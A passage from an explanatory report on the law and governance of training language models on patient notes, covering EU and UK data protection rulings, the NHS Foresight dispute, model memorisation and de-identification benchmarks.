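Deleting "retired church organist" might not anonymise the note. The hospital still has the original, and the combination of the dose change, the bleed and the allergy could be unique to one patient in its files. As long as the hospital can link the stripped note to the original, the stripped note is pseudonymised data for the hospital.

*EDPS v SRB* bears directly on the separate question of whether pseudonymised data is also personal data in a developer's hands. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. People complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive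 their data.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a summary of the ruling of 4 September 2025, pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if pseudonymisation effectively prevents that recipient from identifying the people concerned. However, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, and the judges assessed identifiability at that point and from the SRB's perspective. Whether Deloitte, the recipient, could later identify those people did not affect that duty. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation are identical to the GDPR's, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

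If Keller's hospital sends pseudonymised notes to an outside developer and keeps the key, the notes are still personal data for the hospital. It has to tell patients about the developer if it intends to share their data. The developer can argue that the notes are anonymous in its hands, but lacking the key is not enough to show this. It could still identify patients by comparing details in the free text with news reports, obituaries or other data it holds. A contract forbidding such comparisons reduces the risk, but the identifying details remain in the notes.

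The EDPB has since moved towards the court's position. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that a dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another under the new draft. The draft is to replace a 2014 opinion, which treated data as anonymous if nobody could use it to single out a person, link their records or infer information about them. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, and authorities may still change the text. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) advises reassessing anonymised datasets periodically, because AI may make identification easier, so hospitals would also have to revisit old decisions.

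### When the model itself is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) proposed a test for deciding when a model's weights contain patient information. US regulators have no such test. Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both risks depend on the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

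The EDPB says that a model built to give out information about people in its training data can never be anonymous. An example would be a model tuned to answer questions about Keller from memory. A summariser that receives her note in the prompt does not need to retain information about earlier patients, so its developers can at least try to show that it is anonymous.

The EDPB lists evidence that authorities may consider:

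- how the developer chose the data and reduced the personal information in it
- whether training limited overfitting or used differential privacy
- how the model performed against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat training text
- who can reach the model, since a tool for staff exposes patients to fewer people than published weights
- the developer's records of these choices and tests

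None of these is decisive on its own, and passing a test is evidence of protection only against the attacks it covered. The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on identifiable notes would almost certainly fail. Even for a better model, an average score near chance would not be enough, because the standard protects each patient.

Regulators have disagreed about whether large language models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they do not, because their weights hold only statistical relationships between pieces of words. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took the view that weights can retain the information in another mathematical form if someone can extract it. Experiments that recover long passages of notes support the EDPB's view. Its opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts.

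If a developer trained a model unlawfully, anonymity also affects what happens next. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- The developer keeps using a model that retains personal data. Authorities decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- Another organisation starts using such a model. It should have checked where the training data came from, and whether an authority or court had found a breach. A hospital buying a summariser from a vendor would be in this position.
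- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model itself, though it still applies to any patient data that staff put into prompts.

Authorities can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully used records. In a serious case they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, after considering whether a lesser remedy such as retraining would be enough. The third situation lets some developers benefit from a past breach, but the EDPB stresses that merely asserting anonymity is not enough, and authorities can still punish the original training.

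### Objections and erasure requests

If the hospital relies on a public task or legitimate interests, Keller can object on grounds relating to her own situation, which might include her depression or having a relative who works at the hospital. The hospital must then stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. Research can continue despite her objection if it is necessary for a public-interest task.

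A patient can ask for erasure if her objection succeeds, if she withdraws the consent the hospital relied on, if the hospital no longer needs the data, or if it used the data unlawfully. Her request does not usually remove the original note, because national law requires hospitals to keep medical records for years. Researchers may also refuse if erasure would make their study impossible or seriously impair it, though losing one note from several hundred thousand would rarely do either.

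What the hospital must do after a successful request depends on where her information is:

- In the training dataset, it deletes her note and any copies, including summaries and preference pairs made from it. Copy-forward means that it should search every later note too. If it threw away the key and can no longer tell which notes are hers, it need not act unless she supplies information that identifies them.
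- In the model, nothing follows if the model is truly anonymous. If it is not, the hospital is still processing her data whenever it runs the model, and deleting the dataset alone does not end this.
- In the logs, it has to find the prompts and outputs about her and decide which ones it must keep, for example as evidence of what a doctor saw. A short retention period makes this much easier.

The opinion does not settle whether one valid request obliges a hospital to retrain a model. The EDPB mentions techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training as extra safeguards, but does not treat them as equivalent to erasure. Current unlearning methods often leave the information recoverable, so a hospital that relied on one would struggle to prove that Keller's data was gone. Retraining without her note is safer, but the GDPR normally gives the hospital one month to respond,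 extendable by two months for complex requests, which leaves little time to collect several requests and retrain once for all of them.

A hospital can avoid some of this by telling patients about the project early and giving them time to object before training begins.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will give outsiders a common way to obtain health records for research, policy and development. Its rules on this "secondary use" apply from 26 March 2029 to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and from 26 March 2031 to some others, such as genetic data. A hospital that tunes a model on its own notes will still rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

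A company that wants notes from twenty hospitals will apply to a health data access body, a public authority in each member state. The application must explain the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards. Training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, is a permitted purpose if it is part of health-related research. Using records to set insurance terms or to advertise to patients is forbidden. The access body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. If it grants a permit, the hospitals must provide the data even if they disapprove of the project.

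The company will get anonymous data if that is enough for its purpose. Otherwise it can receive pseudonymised data without the key. It will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computing system from which it may download only non-personal data.

This last condition could be a serious obstacle for language models. The company will want to take the tuned weights away, but if the model can reproduce patients' notes, the weights are arguably personal data and cannot leave. An access body will therefore need a way to judge whether a model is anonymous. The Regulation sets no numerical threshold for memorisation, but the EDPB's criteria are an obvious starting point.

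Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. An opt-out applies only to permits that access bodies grant afterwards, so it does not remove records from a project already under way or affect a model already trained. Countries may make limited exceptions to the opt-out for important public-interest work. Opting out is simpler than objecting under the GDPR, which requires Keller to explain why her situation is special.

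### What UK law adds

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, so a hospital in Leeds would still need a lawful basis and a condition for processing health data. According to the Medical Research Council's *Using data about people in research*, NHS bodies and universities usually rely on public task as their lawful basis for research, while companies and charities usually rely on legitimate interests. Consent is rarely the lawful basis. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that scientific research can be commercial. New rulings from the EU court and opinions from the European Data Protection Board do not bind British courts, although judges can take them into account.

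The common law, which judges develop through cases, imposes a separate duty of confidentiality. Keller told her doctor about the bleed in confidence, so the hospital may not pass identifiable details to people outside her care without her consent or another legal justification. Having a lawful basis under the UK GDPR does not satisfy this duty. A hospital can therefore need a patient's consent to disclose her details while relying on a different lawful basis under the UK GDPR.

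The duty applies even to anonymising notes. The Health Research Authority's *Data access and re-identification risk intervention*, guidance for England, treats sending confidential notes to a technology developer for anonymisation as a disclosure, so the hospital first needs explicit consent or another legal basis. In the United States, a vendor can do the same work if its business associate agreement permits it. An English hospital therefore has good reason to anonymise notes with its own staff and computers before sending them out.

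The main alternative to consent in England and Wales is section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which lets authorities set aside the duty of confidentiality for medical research and some other purposes. An independent advisory group reviews applications and considers whether seeking consent or using anonymous data would be practicable. In England, patients can use a national opt-out to keep their confidential information from being used for research and planning, though this generally does not cover anonymous data. Disputes about who agreed to what can disrupt even an officially approved arrangement, as when the developers of Foresight, an NHS model, paused work in 2025 after GPs' representatives complained.

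The Health Research Authority warns that giving anonymous data to a new recipient, or letting them view it remotely, may make it personal data again if they have other information to match it with.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. One change would have redefined personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the person it described. Another would have stated explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI.

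Member states opposed the AI provision in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but restored it in the position they agreed on 21 October, which kept the existing definition of personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. None of this is law yet, because the two sides must then negotiate.

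The restored provision would be of little use for a hospital's summariser. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the related exception for health data covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally. Developers would have to delete such data when they found it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. A hospital that tunes a model on clinical notes uses health data deliberately, so it would still need one of the existing exceptions in Article 9.

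A proposed article on pseudonymisation could matter more. It would add to the GDPR the principle that pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party who cannot identify anyone from it. An outside developer could then receive notes with less legal risk, provided that the free text did not identify patients. The exemption would not cover a vendor acting on the hospital's behalf. It would also end if the developer passed the data to someone who could identify the patients. Giving the hospital that supplied the notes a model that reproduces them might count as passing on the data.

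Supporters mostly argue that the present rules are hard to apply. In *Digital Regulation*, the law firm Osborne Clarke expects the AI proposals to bring more legal certainty without reversing existing policy. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, Ireland, which led the negotiations, says that the package will cut compliance costs and help European companies compete. Some businesses think that member states have given up too much. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains of a step in the wrong direction.

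Critics say the AI provision favors large technology companies. In *AI*, a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, founder Max Schrems calls the provision "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group says companies could build models with data that people entered decades ago and never expected to be used this way, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. KIberblick interprets the text as less drastic because developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Latvia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that a special exception for AI would undermine the principle that the GDPR applies equally to every technology.

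The original definition of personal data drew criticism from regulators too. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said that it would narrow the concept further than the court's rulings had, and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. If each company's duties depended only on whether it could identify the patient, Keller's note could pass through several companies without being treated as her personal data, until it reached someone who knew the organist.

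## How hospitals and health systems decide who may use notes

HIPAA and the GDPR set out when a hospital may use patient notes, but neither requires it to share them with everyone who has a lawful purpose. A hospital can turn down a lawful project because the team wants more notes than it needs, a better prompt might do the same job, nobody has time to supervise the vendor, or patients would be surprised to learn of it. Hospitals also set conditions, such as where the notes must stay and whether a trained model can leave.

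### From request to audit

The names and order of the steps vary, and smaller hospitals combine some of them. If a team at Keller's hospital wanted to tune its discharge summariser on old notes, it would typically go through eight:

1. Request. The team states which notes it wants, what it will do with them, who will see them and why fewer would not be enough. Five years of cardiology discharge notes are easier to justify than every note in the hospital.
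2. Ethics review. A board considers whether the project could harm patients and whether it needs their consent. If the board decides that the work is quality improvement and not research, it may leave the rest to other reviewers.
3. Data access committee. Clinicians, privacy staff and sometimes patients judge whether the benefit justifies the use. They can refuse a project that breaks no law, or shrink it, for example by excluding psychiatric notes.
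4. Security review. Specialists check where the notes and the model will be stored, who can log in, and whether any software sends text to outside servers. For a language model they also need to check the prompts and logs.
5. Contract. The hospital and any outside party agree on permitted uses, storage and deletion, for the weights as well as the notes.
6. Secure data environment. The team works on the notes inside a controlled computing system and cannot download them.
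7. Output check. Someone outside the team inspects whatever the team wants to take out.
8. Audit. The hospital later compares what people did with what it approved, and closes their accounts when permission ends.

The NHS medication study by Normand and colleagues followed much of this path. They submitted a request form and a data protection impact assessment, and a data access group in Cheshire and Merseyside approved the study. The approved environment held the pseudonymised records and two powerful graphics processors, so the researchers could run leading open models there without sending the records elsewhere. They had access from 8 June to 8 November 2025. They did not need each patient's consent, but the organisations responsible for the data could withdraw their whole patient population.

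### The Five Safes

Many British secure data environments organise these decisions around the Five Safes, a framework that began at the Office for National Statistics. It asks five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the hospital trust the researchers to follow the rules, and have they had training?
- Safe data: how easily could someone identify a patient from what remains in the records?
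- Safe settings: does the computing system prevent unauthorised access and copying?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything about a patient?

A strong safeguard in one area can make up for a weaker one in another. For example, a committee might let researchers see Keller's note with its dates intact in a system that blocks downloads, but require the dates to be removed before the note is sent to a company.

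The Five Safes framework depends on the honesty and care of whoever applies it. *The Adolescent Health Study*, an article by the British health privacy campaign group medConfidential, argues that the framework cannot protect data against deliberate decisions by the data's owners. The article's example is UK Biobank, a large research collection of volunteers' health data, which said it followed the framework while its analysis platform had a function for downloading the data.

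### Can anyone check a model's weights?

Output checking was developed for tables, charts and statistical results. If a table showed only one 71-year-old woman admitted with a stomach bleed in March, a checker would see that she could be identified and could merge her into a wider age group. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 14-gigabyte file of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking through it whether it contains a record of her bleed.

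A checker can test the model by trying to extract training notes, but the result depends on what the checker tries. A checker who had tried only patients' names on the model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained might have approved it for release and missed the information that could be extracted using appointment details.

Models trained on coded events are somewhat easier to assess. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes data preparation for ETHOS, which turns hospital records into sequences of coded events. Software replaces each continuous measurement with the tenth of the range it falls into, and exact times with rough intervals. A model trained this way cannot reproduce a doctor's sentence because it was never trained on one, though it might still reproduce a rare series of diagnoses. Patients with very long histories are much easier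 to single out. In the ETHOS training data, the median patient's record has 337 tokens and the longest has 221,352.

The safest policy is to keep the weights inside the environment permanently and release only checked results, but a model locked in a research system cannot help a doctor on a ward. A less restrictive policy is to share weights only with people who already have permission to use the training data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports this policy for a model trained on Taiwan's national records. Publishing weights freely requires much stronger evidence, because the hospital cannot recall them if someone later finds a better attack.

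A hospital that trains a summariser on its own computers for its own wards avoids some of this, since the weights stay where the notes already are. But more people may have access to the summariser than have permission to read the notes it was trained on. A ward clerk who cannot open Keller's record might still be able to query a model trained on it.

### What the Foresight researchers built

England's health service faced these questions on a national scale with Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. It might predict a stroke, for example, after an irregular heartbeat, a warfarin prescription and an admission for a stomach bleed. The original version used software to turn the free text of hospital notes into coded concepts (*Foresight*, 2022). Researchers tried it at two NHS trusts in London, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley (Maudsley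 Biomedical Research Centre, 2025).

For the national version, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Llama 2, Meta's open language model, on coded events from about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses, procedures and medications, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), report about 8 billion events from eight datasets. The training data contained no free-text notes. The team considered the data "broad but shallow" and hoped to add notes, blood tests and scans.

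The records and the model stayed in NHS England's Secure Data Environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data, the model or its outputs. According to the slides, the model's predictions also had to stay in the environment, under the same data sharing agreement as the records, and the data was available only for research related to COVID-19.

Supporters had a serious argument for using everyone's records. Smaller datasets often contain too few people from minority groups or with rare diseases, and a model trained on them may work badly for those patients. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the model could identify opportunities for early treatment that might save lives. The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre had arranged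 the researchers' access, hoped it would help prevent heart attacks and strokes. These were hopes for later research, since the team had not yet published results from the national model.

### The complaint about pandemic records

The trouble came from the GP records. Early in the pandemic, the NHS collected the coded GP histories of patients across England for COVID-19 purposes, except for patients who had opted out through their GP. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), brought together a consortium to study heart disease and COVID-19. The consortium then got access to this collection and others under one broad agreement. Foresight was one project under that agreement. HDR UK's register gives its start date as 3 December 2023 and its latest approval date as 22 December.

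GPs' representatives objected after the researchers publicised the model in May 2025. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known about this use of the records. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that the two bodies' joint committee on GP computing wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

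NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It defended the project's safeguards, saying that only approved researchers could work on the data and that NHS staff had to check that results could not identify a patient before the results were released. It added that the advisory group representing GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

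The dispute centers on that last point. medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), dates the advisory group's discussions to June 2020 and July 2021, before the AI project existed, and reports no minutes in which the advisory group considered Foresight. Both accounts can be true. GPs' representatives may have reviewed a broad pandemic agreement but not been asked about Foresight, a general model of patient histories that researchers began building under that agreement in 2023.

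The data science centre's own board approved individual projects, usually within about a month. NHS England described the process as rigorous and noted that members of the public took part. But when it suspended Foresight in early June 2025, NHS England also ended this arrangement and sent the centre's pending projects to its independent advisory group on data. The group did not support most of them, though the centre's board had already approved them. It later considered eight rewritten projects and advised that their published outputs must serve COVID-19 purposes and that any creation of data models should be transparent. According to medConfidential, HDR UK never submitted Foresight to the group.

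The two sides also disagreed about whether the records were personal data. The British Heart Foundation and a government minister called them anonymous. medConfidential says that NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but left the other fields untouched. A mother of three could therefore be the only person in the data with her combination of delivery dates, and anyone who knew those dates could find the rest of her history. According to the group, NHS England held that no personal data was involved, so patients had no data protection rights over its use.

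A person would still need access to the secure environment to look that mother up, and none of the complaints alleges that anyone did. medConfidential accepts that the model remained under NHS England's control, and even that researchers could have done the project safely by following the agreed process. The case against Foresight is strongest on permission and purpose. The group also complains that the researchers had no plan for proving that the model's weights contained no personal data. The lack of a plan matters little while the model stays in the secure environment, but it would be a good reason to refuse any request to take the model out.

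### The regulator and the 2026 preprint

The ICO looked into a complaint from the BMA and later also heard from medConfidential. Much of what is publicly known about the outcome comes from medConfidential, which is a party to the dispute. It reports that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access, and that the ICO accepted this and treated NHS England as the controller. The complaint against HDR UK then went no further. medConfidential also reports that the ICO found Foresight had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that it was COVID-19 research. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an ICO log entry from September, records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone asked to see it.

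In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they write that before NHS England paused their access, they had trained several versions, one of them on the full dataset, generated predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes, and run a first evaluation. They had not yet asked to export the combined predictions, so those had not been through the output check. NHS England had nevertheless stated in a case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". If the preprint is right, nobody outside the secure environment had seen evidence for that claim.

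medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the regulator. It directs anyone who wants the data to contact the data science centre, and credits one author with having "coordinated approvals". Neither detail proves much, since an office can handle enquiries and paperwork for decisions that someone else makes. The centre's own procedures are better evidence for medConfidential, because they state that its board "decides whether each project is approved".

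Foresight remains on hold, according to medConfidential's article, published after the preprint. The preprint calls for a way to use such models in live care, and acknowledges that this will require transparent governance, public engagement and testing in real clinics.

### What the 2026 Directions on GP data allow

In February 2026 the government issued new Directions (formal instructions to NHS England) that allow the use of GP data with the patient's explicit consent. Ministers had earlier announced plans to share GP records for "consented cohorts", meaning research studies such as UK Biobank whose volunteers have agreed to take part.

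medConfidential describes the Directions as formally tearing up the promise that the pandemic collection was for COVID-19 only. Records collected for that purpose can indeed now serve another, but only for people who have agreed. The Foresight researchers did not ask 57 million people for consent, so the Directions give them no permission to resume. Nor do they let a developer train a model on the GP records of the whole population.

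Patients who agree may differ from the rest, so a model trained only on their records could also lose much of the coverage that Foresight's supporters valued.

### Two failures inside American institutions

An approval process protects patient data only when staff follow it. In 2026 Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to a tool the institution had not approved. The safe setting failed as a control because someone with access to patient data could copy it into a system that no security reviewer had cleared. A written policy does little to prevent this. A hospital can block uploads to unapproved services and give staff an approved tool good enough that they have less reason to look for another.

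Weill Cornell Medicine reported the same year that patient information had been used improperly in AI research. The failure appears to have been in project approval, which should ensure that every use of patient data has an authorised purpose. Secure storage does not ensure this, because a researcher whose login opens all the records for an approved study can also use them for an unapproved one. To prevent this, a hospital can give each project a separate copy of only the records it needs and compare access logs with the list of approved projects.

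medConfidential alleges a similar weakness in the consortium behind Foresight. The broad agreement covered 49 linked datasets, and the group says that any project under it could reach all of them. If so, the list of eight datasets in the Foresight slides shows what the researchers say they used, but nothing in the system would have confined them to it.

### What patients accept and whether they are told

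Both sides in the Foresight dispute appealed to public trust. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have permitted, and that a lack of trust would undermine any advances in AI. NHS England said that public involvement kept the project in line with people's expectations. Neither statement cited a survey, and the few members of the public who helped approve the research could not represent 57 million others.

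People's behaviour offers some evidence of whether they object to sharing their records. In 2021 the government announced a plan to collect GP records for planning and research. More than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month, and the plan collapsed. That was only about 2% of England's population, so most people did not object strongly enough to opt out. But many had probably never heard of the plan, so the fact that they didn't opt out is poor evidence that they consented.

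Opposition can be stronger when an organisation breaks a promise. A Scottish government survey asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about their lives, including, for older pupils, their sexual experiences. The form said that nobody would share their answers. medConfidential, drawing on BBC reports, recounts that half of Scotland's 32 councils pulled out over concerns about consent and anonymity. After people learned that outside researchers could apply for the answers, the outcry led the government and researchers to delete the data. The promise resembles the COVID-19 restriction on GP records, although the survey did not involve medical notes.

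Patients had little chance to learn about Foresight before the publicity in 2025. medConfidential found that NHS England's public register of data uses listed the broad agreement but did not describe the AI project. A summary was available on the data science centre's website, where few patients would have looked. The announcement by King's College London did include a comment that it is important for people to know how their health data is used. Even patients who knew about the project could not have used the national opt-out to exclude their data, because NHS England did not apply it to data used for pandemic purposes.

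In a comment under the Digital Health News report, one patient asked how to find out whether the project had used their records, and whether their GP would know. The GP was unlikely to know, because the profession's representatives had not known.

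## De-identifying notes before training

Hospitals often de-identify notes before training a model on them. HIPAA does not restrict notes that meet its de-identification standard, and a model cannot memorise a name that is missing from its training data. Good software finds about 95% of the identifiers in tests on real notes, but it also deletes some medical facts by mistake. Even when the software finds every identifier, the remaining text can sometimes identify a patient.

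The work has three steps. Software finds the identifiers, then removes or replaces them, and people check a sample of the results.

### Finding the identifiers

Rule-based tools look for patterns, such as a number next to the name of a month, and compare words with lists of names and places. Trained taggers are small language models that label each word as a patient's name, a date, an ordinary word and so on. Developers train them on notes with the identifiers already marked. A user can also prompt a general language model to return the note with the identifiers replaced, and a hospital can fine-tune one to do this.

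Researchers score all of these by recall and precision:

> recall = identifiers removed ÷ all identifiers in the notes
>
> precision = identifiers removed ÷ everything removed

Low recall harms privacy because real names and dates stay in the text, while low precision harms clinical content because the software deletes words that identify nobody. Keller's note contains three details on the Safe Harbor list: her name and two dates. Suppose a tool removes "Maria Keller" and "3 March", misses "10 March", and deletes her dose, "3 mg", after mistaking it for a date. Its recall and precision are both two-thirds. Leaving "retired church organist" in the note affects neither score, because occupations are not on the list.

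### Replacing them

Deleting Keller's dates, or masking them with "[date]", loses her week without warfarin. The software can instead move all her dates by the same number of days and replace her name with an invented one, called a surrogate. With a shift of 37 days, the note becomes:

> Helen Brandt, 71, is a retired church organist with atrial fibrillation. She stopped warfarin on 9 April after a stomach bleed and restarted it on 16 April at 3 mg daily, down from 5 mg. She has had no further bleeding. She is allergic to penicillin, which causes a rash. She needs a repeat clotting test in one week.

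The seven-day gap is still there. If the software had shifted the dates separately, by 37 days and 12 days, the note would have Keller restarting the drug on 22 March, before she stopped it. The software also has to use the same shift in all her other notes, or events from different notes could end up in the wrong order.

Surrogates also help hide names that the tool misses. If the tool masks 99 names and misses one, the remaining name is obviously real, but a reader cannot easily pick it out among 99 invented names.

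In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) released 1,381 real notes from Stanford that they had treated in this way. The software shifted each patient's dates by a fixed number of days between 3 and 90, calculated from the patient's identifier. Record numbers kept their length and format, and ages stayed the same unless they were over 89.

Consistency is harder to achieve for people than for dates. Das, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach*, give an example of a note with inconsistent replacements. In the original, a patient born in 1973 says in September 2023 that a knee began to hurt around their 50th birthday. The altered note changes the year of birth to 1980 but keeps the reference to the 50th birthday, even though the patient would now be 43. The original also refers to one doctor as both "Jon Smith" and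 "J Smith", but the altered note replaces these with the names of two different people, "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper".

The system from Das and colleagues at Oracle links different mentions of the same person and shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount. They tested it on 400 documents about 50 patients, half of them real records. It preserved 97.8% of the time intervals, compared with 20.9% for a prompted language model and 11.8% for random date shifting. The random method scored so low that it probably shifted each date separately. A single shift per patient, as in SHIELD, should preserve the interval between any two dates the software finds, and it needs no language model. But it would not correct a phrase such as "last Tuesday", and it could move a case of winter flu to July.

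### How the methods compare

The SHIELD notes cover a wide range of ages, ethnic groups, note types and lengths. A language model first marked likely identifiers, then two people reviewed each note, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Posada and colleagues then tested four general language models. They also used one of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label about 13,000 other notes, and trained a tagger with 184 million weights on these. The tagger runs on an ordinary workstation inside the hospital, whereas processing all of Stanford's notes with Gemini would cost about $694,000 by their estimate.

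*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford University Hospitals. Two clinicians marked the identifiers in every record, so the researchers could also measure how well one clinician does alone. The tests were run in 2024, and the language models among the nine are now old.

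*Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bordeaux study of notes that nurses typed as patients arrived at an emergency department. Prompting small open models did not work, so the researchers fine-tuned three of them on 6,097 notes and tested them on another 3,000.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston.

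| Notes | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Stanford | Small tagger trained on Gemini's labels | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Oxford | One clinician | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Oxford | Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Oxford | GPT-4, prompted with ten examples | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Oxford | AnonCAT tagger, fine-tuned locally | 0.85 | 0.98 |
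| Bordeaux | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Bordeaux | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Bordeaux | Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Houston | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Houston | OpenMed tagger | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Houston | Pattern matching alone | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Scores from different hospitals are not directly comparable. The Stanford figures give equal weight to nine kinds of identifier, including rare ones. Giving equal weight to each individual identifier instead raises the small tagger's recall to 0.88. The Bordeaux notes are short, and only 31% of them contained any identifier.

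The best language model or commercial service at each hospital did well, but no method was best at every hospital. Model size predicted performance poorly. Mixtral is much larger than Mistral 7B, yet it missed far more identifiers. Some small models reached high recall by deleting almost everything. In Oxford, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights found 99% of identifiers at a precision of 0.08, so more than nine in ten of its deletions were mistakes.

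Averages also hide how well a tool finds the identifiers that matter most. On the Stanford notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of dates and 95% of patients' names, but only 66% of locations. Many of the location errors were partial, since the model caught 90% of the individual tokens in them. Only 31 of the 6,901 names in the Oxford records belonged to patients, and nearly all the rest belonged to staff, so the study provides little evidence of how well the tools protect patients' names.

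Taggers often do badly on notes from another hospital. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites one that found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. The Stanford tagger found 79% of hospital names in SHIELD but 39% in an older public collection. The paper argues for combining rules, taggers and a language model that runs inside the hospital.

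Training a tagger on local records can help it find some identifiers, but sometimes makes it miss more of others. In Oxford, the AnonCAT tagger at first found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise internal extensions and pager numbers. After fine-tuning on 365 local records, it found 99% of phone numbers, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%.

A tagger trained on real notes may memorise them, which is why Dorémus and colleagues did not share their model. Training on synthetic notes could avoid this. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that a Dutch tagger trained only on synthetic text found 90.3% of identifiers in real primary-care notes, compared with 87.0% for one trained on real hospital notes. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters found 60.8%.

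### What 99% recall leaves behind

Notes in SHIELD contain 7.4 identifiers on average. At that rate, 100,000 similar notes would contain about 740,000 identifiers, and even 99% recall would leave 7,400 in place. The small tagger's overall recall of 88% would leave about 89,000, including roughly 9,000 patients' names.

Because clinicians copy text from earlier notes into new ones, some of the missed names would be repeats of the same name. Fewer patients would therefore be exposed than there are missed names, but the model would be more likely to memorise each one's name.

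When notes contain several identifiers, the share of notes that are completely clean can be lower than recall, the share of identifiers removed. In Bordeaux, Mistral 7B removed 96% of identifiers but fully cleaned 93% of the notes that had any. Identifiers remained in 63 notes, most often the name of a town or a health facility. Only four of these notes still contained a person's name, and one of those names was a patient's.

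### Checking a sample

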